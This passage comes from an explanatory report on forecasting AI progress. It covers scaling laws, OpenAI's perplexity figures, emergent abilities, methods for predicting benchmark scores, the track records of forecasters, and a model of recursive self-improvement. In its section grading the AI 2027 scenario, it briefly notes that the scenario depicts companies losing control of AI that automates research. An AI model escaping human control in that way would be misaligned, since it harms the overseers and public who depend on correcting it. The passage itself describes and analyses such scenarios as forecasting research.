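The forecast depended on building and training the small models the same way as the large one. If a developer changes the architecture, the mix of training data or the way it splits text into tokens, the old constants may no longer apply, and the developer has to train a new set of small models. Developers do this routinely, because a few small runs cost far less than a large run that goes wrong.

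### OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 to 2026

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Compression software can literally use a model's predictions to store text, using fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigned higher probability. A million tokens of code would take about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and about 137 kilobytes at the loss of 0.76 that OpenAI later reached.

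The post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The Hindustan Times explains that the test data is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out from training. OpenAI has long preferred such data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the company also relied on it to judge that model, because public tests, or close variants of them, often appear in training data from the internet.

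Machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms. If Pachocki's figures do as well, they convert as follows.

| Base model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability on the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Upper bound for recent models | 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% |
| Model with the 2026 mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
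| Range Pachocki expects to come next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These differences are small for models with such different abilities. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The last row is his extrapolation. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that it is not the limit he wants developers to adopt. He does want the industry to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

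The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen very unevenly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for a model that OpenAI has not released. If GPT-5.2's loss was near GPT-4's 0.91, the loss fell by more than 0.11 in under a year, compared with 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

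The flat stretch occurred partly because OpenAI was not scaling up. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the old pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size needed at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, many of them already used to serve customers. Training models to reason was a much cheaper way to improve them at the time.

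GPT-4.5, which was larger, had come out in February 2025 to a disappointed reception, and many people concluded that gains from pretraining had plateaued. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as the first evidence from inside a closed company that they had not. The figures support him for 2026. They also show that there had been a real plateau, at least at OpenAI, but that people were wrong to assume it would last.

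In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI has not published the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

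### Comparing one company's figures with another's

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. One is that developers test on different data and train on different mixtures, so their numbers are hard to compare. For example, most of the gap between Chinchilla's 1.94 and GPT-3.5's 0.99 probably has nothing to do with the quality of the models, because Chinchilla's figure is for general text and GPT-3.5's is for code, which is much easier to predict.

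The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, also makes losses hard to compare. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the same file contains fewer of them and each is harder to guess. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total penalty of 910. A second model predicts the file equally well, so its total penalty is also 910, but its tokenizer cuts the file into only 900 tokens. Its loss is therefore 1.01, which looks worse than GPT-3.5's.

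This could affect OpenAI's own series. The company moved to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, later models would look worse than they are, and the flat stretch could hide some real progress after GPT-4. The change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had since gone back to shorter tokens.

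Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total penalty by the number of bytes in the file, which is the same whatever the tokenizer. The choice of test data still affects the comparison. If an outside body scored every company's base models per byte on text written after all the models had finished training, the results would be reasonably comparable. Companies would have to give that body access to models they normally keep private.

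For now, outsiders have to take OpenAI's numbers largely on trust, because they don't have the code snapshot or the base models. OpenAI showed competitors where it stands by publishing the numbers, which is some reason to believe them. But OpenAI is also asking the industry to base limits on this measure and has an interest in making it look good.

Microsoft may have provided one partial check. According to a Japanese article carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same dataset, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If this is accurate, a second company has been able to run the test. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and its result doesn't show whether OpenAI's figures for its own models are right. Suleyman also cautions that companies' scores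 are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki replies that developers can find ways to compare base models if they first agree to be open about them. Mowshowitz cares most about how the loss changes from one model to the next within a company, so he wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own series even if nobody can yet compare them. That would be enough to show whether each company was speeding up, but not to enforce a common limit.

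### Whether the shape of the curve is real

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

A small dataset affects the trend in loss less than it affects the level. Every model is tested on the same files, so an unusually difficult file raises all their losses, and its effect largely cancels out when models are compared. Random variation in which files were chosen is therefore unlikely to produce a large fall that continues over several models. Leakage is a more serious possibility. If copies or close variants of the held-out code got into later training data, newer models would score better without being better predictors in general.

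The test also covers just one kind of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures a model's fit to 546 separate domains of English and code, because a single loss figure for held-out text hides how the model does on each. A developer that trains on more or better code will lower its loss on code faster than its loss on novels or legal documents, and AI companies have had strong commercial reasons to do that. Some of the 2026 fall in loss could therefore reflect a change in OpenAI's training data. The company could settle the matter by publishing losses on several other kinds of text.

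### What loss does not capture

Pachocki also accepts that nobody cares about perplexity for its own sake. It doesn't correspond to any useful task, and it matters because he expects lower loss to bring new abilities. Google DeepMind researchers, cited by PYMNTS, add that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate.

A model can have a lower loss than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose that on a series of yes-or-no questions, one model always gives the right answer a probability of 51%. If it picks the likelier answer, it is right every time, but its loss is 0.67. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on eight questions out of ten and 30% on the other two. Picking the likelier answer makes it right only 80% of the time, but its loss is 0.25 because it is so confident when it is correct. Loss and accuracy usually improve together across large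 models trained in similar ways, but small differences in loss are weak evidence of a difference in accuracy.

O'Shei makes the more practical objection that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once someone gives it an API key, the credential that lets software use an online service. He is right, but this is mainly an objection to using perplexity as a safety test, and Pachocki presents it as a measure of general intelligence. A company would still need other tests to find out whether a model behaves well.

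The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining. Writing out intermediate steps before answering makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, the 50% time horizon measured by METR rose about sixtyfold, while OpenAI's training loss hardly changed.

Loss fell steeply in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, showed no matching acceleration up to GPT-6 Astra, which is also awkward for Pachocki. Gains from post-training may have slowed just as gains from pretraining returned, or the index may be slow to reflect what better pretraining makes possible.

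The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, which is the E in the scaling law. It is above zero because no model could predict every programmer's choice of variable name, but how far above depends on how much of the code is unpredictable. The floor changes what a given improvement means. If it is 0.6, OpenAI removed nearly half of the removable loss by going from 0.91 to 0.76, but if it is 0.3, OpenAI removed a quarter. Using the corrected Chinchilla exponents purely as an illustration, matching that improvement with an unchanged method would take about 40 times as much compute in the first case and about five times in the second.

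Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, the loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger jump in intelligence. If he is right, the loss will be harder to interpret, because a flattening curve could mean either that progress is running out or that the largest jumps are about to come. Nobody could tell which without a good estimate of the floor.

### Forecasting a run and forecasting a discovery

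A developer can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a planned run, given the method, the number of parameters and the amount of data. The law doesn't predict when developers will reach a given loss. The loss of next year's best model also depends on how much compute companies buy, how much of it they use for pretraining, and whether researchers find a better method.

A better method changes the constants. If a new architecture reaches the same loss with half the compute, the developer can match a run twice as large for the same money. Such gains have been fairly regular on average. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. An average over a decade doesn't help much to predict whether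 an important idea will arrive next spring or in three years. The rate could also change if AI systems begin to find many of the ideas themselves, which Pachocki thinks could happen as soon as 2027.

Compute is easier to forecast because chips and data centres take time to build. You (2025) estimated from the supply of chips that no company would carry out a pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027. But companies also choose how to use the chips they have. Someone who knew all of OpenAI's constants in 2023 could have worked out roughly what loss a larger GPT-4 would reach, but not that the company would put most of its effort into reasoning for the next three years, or that its models' loss would start falling again in 2026.

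## Predicting which abilities a model will have

A developer can forecast its next model's loss fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and a single skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If an old model gave those answers a probability of 10% and a new one gives them 90%, the new model has learned to add, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.0002. OpenAI gives its losses to two decimal places, so two of its models could have the same published loss and differ in many skills that each affect it this little.

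### Sudden jumps and harsh scoring

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they get larger. On tasks such as unscrambling words or multiplying two-digit numbers, smaller models did little better than chance, but beyond a certain size the scores rose sharply. Researchers call such abilities emergent because the results of weaker models did not indicate that they would appear.

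Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford University and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. A ten-step calculation usually earns a point only if the final answer is right, which normally requires every step to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Ten steps all right | A hundred steps all right |
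|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 80% | 11% | practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it barely shows in the ten-step score, whereas raising it from 90% to 99% lifts that score from 35% to 90%. Tests with few problems make the jump look even more sudden. A model with 60% accuracy per step solves about one ten-step problem in 165, so on a test of 100 problems it will score zero more often than not. Researchers who gave a mark for each correct step, or who used a test with many more problems, would detect the improvement earlier.

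This explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter. A proof with one false step fails even if the other nine are sound, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters outside the test. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, yet had crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve many much harder coding problems. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with the table. OpenAI could not have predicted the change from its loss figures, because GPT-5.2's loss was about the same as GPT-4's.

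The arithmetic also makes long tasks hard to forecast. To predict whether a model will complete a hundred-step task, a developer has to know whether it will get 99% or 99.9% of the steps right, and telling those rates apart takes a test with thousands of single-step questions.

Real models don't follow the arithmetic very closely either. If every step carried the same independent risk, a model's 50% time horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. In METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, it is about ten times as long. This is probably because failures cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did even among tasks of similar length. If so, a forecaster would need to know which tasks contain a step the model can't do, and couldn't tell that from average accuracy per step.

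The 2023 reply explains how steady gains in accuracy per step can produce a jump in the accuracy of finished answers. Its largest gap is that it doesn't explain why a model reaches 95% on a particular kind of step at one size and not at another.

### From probabilities to a multiple-choice score

Multiple-choice scores have been hard to forecast, even though they should be easier because the model only has to prefer one of a few answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the reason by tracing how the final score is calculated from the model's probabilities.

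The researchers tested five families of open models, ranging from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on 12 well-known benchmarks. One was ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions from school exams. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute improved the score, and 0 means that the two were unrelated.

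1. It begins with the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of the questions, this number had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. The testing software converts the logarithm back into a probability. The models stay in the same order, so the rank correlations don't change.
3. The software throws out everything except the answers on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
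4. The software marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share and wrong if it doesn't. The correlations fell again.

The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers tried, the correlations weakened in the same order at least 82% of the time.

Part of the fall at the last step is unavoidable, because a score of right or wrong carries less information than a percentage. In a series of eight models ordered by compute, if the first four get a question wrong and the last four get it right, the rank correlation between score and compute is only 0.87. If only the first model gets it wrong, the correlation is 0.58, although the score still changes only once. This loss of information does not explain the fall at the third step, where the score is still a percentage.

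That fall comes from the probability that models give to wrong answers. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to the correct answer but also to the incorrect ones, probably because they are learning what a plausible answer looks like. An invented example shows how this can spoil a forecast.

| Share of everything the model could write | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2% | 6% |
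| Most tempting wrong answer | 1% | 8% |
| Second wrong answer | 0.5% | 1% |
| Third wrong answer | 0.5% | 1% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 37.5% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The stronger model gives the correct answer three times the probability, and its loss on that answer falls from 3.9 to 2.8. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more. Schaeffer and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a model puts a probability of 40% on the correct answer to a question with four choices. The model is right if it spreads the other 60% evenly over the three wrong answers, but wrong if it puts the whole 60% on one of them. Someone who knows only the probability of the correct answer can't tell whether the model will get the question right.

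These accidents need not cancel out over a long test. Whether a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another matters depends on whether either was almost as probable as the correct one, so an unlucky shift on one question has no matching lucky shift on another. The average probability that a model gives to wrong answers is also a poor guide to the probability of the strongest wrong answer to any one question.

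The finding complicates the 2023 reply, which had suggested that gentler scoring would make progress look smooth, because smooth progress on a test can still be hard to predict. The Brier score, for example, is a gentler score that adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the ones it should have given. It avoids the abrupt switch from wrong to right, but it still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers. It correlated with compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did, and sometimes slightly worse.

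Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling curve for each wrong answer to each question. They found enough regularity to think this might work, but for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The method would also require having the questions in advance. Their models were small and only answered multiple-choice questions, so the results don't apply directly to an agent that writes software. But the agent faces a similar problem, because it fails if a specific tempting mistake is more likely than the right action.

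### Forecasts that have worked

Accuracy on a whole benchmark can follow a regular trend as the training budget grows, even if nobody can derive it from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2026) fit accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They report that a formula with two adjustable constants describes the relationship accurately, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They used sets of smaller runs to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget.

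This prediction succeeded, but over a short range. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Training a model of the largest size in these experiments on the most data would take about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, about 28,000 times fewer than a frontier run of 10^27. The formula may hold at the frontier scale, but experiments this small can't establish that.

A second approach predicts one skill from others. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. The scores overlapped heavily, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. Three numbers per model were enough to account for about 97% of the variation, and the first of them, a kind of general ability, accounted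 for nearly 80%. The researchers then predicted a model's accuracy on some further task with the formula

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, and the weights w and the constant c come from fitting the formula to models already tested on the task.

They tried this on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues called emergent. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted it to even weaker models, because too many of the 47 already scored nearly perfectly. They report mean squared errors, whose square roots give the typical error in percentage points.

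| Task | Error when predicting from other benchmarks | Error when predicting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 points | 11 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 points | 14 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 points | 25 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 points | 35 points |

With an error of 6 to 11 points, forecasters can predict roughly when models will acquire a skill, but they can't reliably rank similar models. Compute was a worse predictor, probably because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of it. Those differences would be less of a problem for a company forecasting its own next model.

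The group also published its forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. It reports that the forecasts were accurate. This test is better evidence than the first because nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit models that did not yet exist.

The fitted curves also help with the dispute over sudden jumps in ability. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute that one of Meta's Llama 2 models would have needed to match it. Scores on three-digit subtraction climb from 10% to 90% with about a sixfold increase in this equivalent compute, while the same climb in unscrambling words takes about a 160-fold increase. Neither curve has a break. But a researcher who tests models spaced a hundredfold apart, as successive GPT models were, could easily see subtraction go from near failure to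 near mastery between one model and the next. Many apparent jumps are probably steep but continuous improvements that researchers measured at too few points.

Ruan and colleagues also had some success predicting how well agents perform. On AgentBench, where models act over many rounds to complete tasks, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from those of weaker models with a typical error of about 1.5 points. On a similar test called AgentBoard, the error for GPT-4 was 6 points. Programming skill had the most influence on both predictions. However, they checked their AgentBench forecasts against only two models and their AgentBoard forecast against one, and they did so before companies began using reinforcement learning at scale to train models to reason and act. Their method covers prompting and simple agent software. They left fine-tuning and heavier computation at the time of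 answering to future work, and those account for much of agents' improvement since.

The method also needs a few models that already do slightly better than chance on the task, because chance-level scores are consistent with both a curve that soon rises and one that never does. It predicts from a model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone must either have built the model or have forecast those scores separately. If the model is planned but not built, the errors of the two forecasts add up.

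### What OpenAI saw as its loss fell

OpenAI, which has more experience with large training runs than almost anyone, describes the training process as predictable but the resulting abilities as unpredictable. In the post that published OpenAI's loss figures, Jakub Pachocki matches abilities to stages in the decline of loss. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. On the company's current test, fluent conversation appeared with GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, and productive step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, at about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at that level.

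The mathematics case is the most informative because OpenAI was looking for this ability. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, The Free Press Journal reports. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. OpenAI had a clear test and knew the loss of each model it tried, but it couldn't predict the loss at which its models would start solving the problems.

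Pachocki expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If OpenAI isn't testing for an ability, it will have no curve to extrapolate for that ability, even if it forecasts the loss accurately.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's harsher verdict that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would fall where on this scale. OpenAI kept the scale private until November 2026, so outsiders had little chance to make such predictions. Pachocki's admission is stronger evidence because OpenAI's own researchers could have made them.

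The idea that abilities depend on reaching a certain loss has some outside support. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Du and colleagues, who claimed that performance on other tasks becomes predictable only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. OpenAI's list is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because Pachocki drew it up afterwards, it has only one or two models at each level, and the company changed its post-training as well as its pretraining along the way.

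In some cases the ability existed before anyone noticed it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unnamed internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that OpenAI hadn't shown that earlier models would fail, and that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the result. A version of GPT-6 Astra also solved ten major open problems before its release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that users then got two existing models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of the ten in an ordinary chat window.

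Repeating a result is easier than finding it, because anyone who tries already knows which of many open problems to pick and may know which way the answer goes. Knowing the direction mattered for one conjecture, which most mathematicians had expected to be true. Even so, the repeats suggest that some of these abilities existed before they were announced. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, so cost was not much of an obstacle. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, but had not spent much on each. What Astra can prove therefore depends partly on how long someone lets it work.

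The Erdős case is hard to explain with a simple link between loss and ability. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If he is right, and the Pro version used the same base model, OpenAI had reached the necessary loss well before any model produced the disproof. The disproof probably also required better post-training and longer reasoning.

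Pachocki could answer that pretraining creates an ability and later training only draws it out, so the ability was present in GPT-4.5 all along. He does separate the two stages this way, and Mint quotes him calling progress in compression "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge". This is hard to test, because an ability that appears while the loss is falling can be credited to the falling loss, and one that appears while the loss is flat can be called latent. Anyone predicting what people will be able to do with next year's models also has to predict what later training will draw out, and the base model's loss doesn't help with that.

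### What a developer can forecast before a run

A developer that plans a training run with five times the compute of its last one, using the same methods, can forecast the loss. It can also forecast the average score over a large set of benchmarks, probably better than the score on any one of them. Gadre and colleagues (2024, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues) found that individual tasks could be hard to predict but that combining dozens of them gave clearer trends. The developer can expect a useful forecast for a single established benchmark if its recent models score clearly above chance and clearly below the maximum. At a hundred times the compute, it would be relying on the curve keeping its shape well beyond the range that Krajewski and colleagues tested.

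Dates are harder to predict than scores, especially for skills that improve steeply with compute. Suppose a forecaster using the curves of Ruan and colleagues predicts a score of 50% but is wrong by a factor of two about how much compute the new model is worth. The true score would be 35% or 65% on unscrambling words, but 16% or 84% on three-digit subtraction, where the model would either usually fail or usually succeed. Such an error is easy to make, because better methods can double what a developer gets from the same compute within a year.

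A developer has no scores to fit a curve to if nobody has written a test for the task. It can write tests for abilities that it expects or fears, and if some models show slight ability, it can start plotting a curve. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt would have been easy to measure, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

New training methods cause the same difficulty, and small trials can mislead. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves for models with and without it on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. For a model equivalent to 10^22 training operations, the curves give an accuracy of 2.5% without the technique and 3% with it. The figures are 7% and 19% at 10^23, and 18% and 64% at 10^24. A developer that tried the technique only on its smallest models would have seen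 little reason to keep it. With results from a few larger models, Ruan and colleagues could project the gain for stronger ones quite accurately, but other people had already invented and tried the technique.

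## How forecasts have fared, and what AI-built AI does to them

Extending a curve is one way to predict AI progress. Expert panels, forecasting sites and AI companies have also published dated predictions, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed.

A good forecasting record is useful only if the future resembles the period it covers. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. If they come to do most of it, progress could speed up in a way that no past trend would show.

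### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
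| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

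The benchmark forecasts were good, though they started from slightly outdated scores. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, but AI Digest didn't add those figures until several weeks after it opened the survey. The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 88%. No single model could easily have reached that score, because all the models Epoch has run have together solved only 87% of the problems.

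The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. OpenAI also raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The forecasters had given this only a 30% chance, because they doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half made forecasts about as accurate as the rest, so predicting next year's benchmarks well is weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

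### Expert panels and company predictions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

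That is a bad miss, but the test has only 15 problems, so a couple of them can make the difference between a good forecast and a poor one. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous four leading models had each solved one problem, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which is a stronger reason to suspect a bias.

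It is too early to check the panel's longer-range forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Forecasts of general AI can't be checked yet either, but we can see how much they change. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and a forecast that moves 13 years in one year is too unstable to plan around. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026, though Metaculus uses a different definition.

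Some of the companies' forecasts seem to overestimate the pace of progress. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical at the time. The forecast period has not quite ended. Recent results in mathematics are impressive, but the forecast covered most disciplines, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

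Other forecasts go beyond what can be measured well. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, as saying it would not be unreasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of the year. METR can't reliably measure time horizons that long, so its data can't be used to check whether she was right.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It describes, stage by stage, how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the AI that results. Because the scenario gives dates and numbers, the group can check it against what actually happens.

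In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65% of the forecast speed, according to a blog post by the software company Apolo. The group later updated the figure to 70% to 90%. Part of that increase may be due to changes in method rather than faster progress, because the group had dropped some older predictions and changed how it estimated others.

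An "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible.

Qualitatively, the scenario did well on the automation of coding and on the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which it put at six months and the group now puts at about seven. It was wrong about politics. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and a survey measure of public concern barely moved. The group also thinks that leading companies have not reached the predicted level of security.

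The group's newer method extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If today's uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a company survey, reaching 20 takes 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 takes nearly four years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on today's uplift, which people mostly estimate by asking engineers for their impressions.

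### How a feedback loop could break the trend

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some commentators use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any contribution by AI to better AI, some to mean growth faster than exponential, and others to mean a process with no people in it. The first is already happening. A forecaster most needs to know whether the process would speed up by itself.

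The loop has four steps.

1. Researchers and AI systems find a better algorithm, so that a developer can reach the same capability with less training compute.
2. The developer uses it to train a more capable model.
3. That model does more or better research than the last one.
4. The extra research produces further improvements, and the loop starts again.

Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The outcome depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. If each gain produces an equal one, progress continues without more people or chips. If it produces a larger one, progress accelerates.

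Suppose a new idea raises a developer's best model by one point on a capability index. At a strength of 0.6, the better model helps to find another 0.6 points, which lead to another 0.36, then 0.22. The gains shrink each round, and their total never exceeds 2.5 points. At a strength of 1.2, the same idea leads to another 1.2 points, then 1.44, then 1.73. After ten rounds the total is 26 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

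A loop can therefore speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. If people keep adding one point at a time and each point eventually becomes 2.5, progress settles at two and a half times the speed it would have without the loop. An observer who saw only that progress had doubled could not tell whether the loop had reached a strength of 1.

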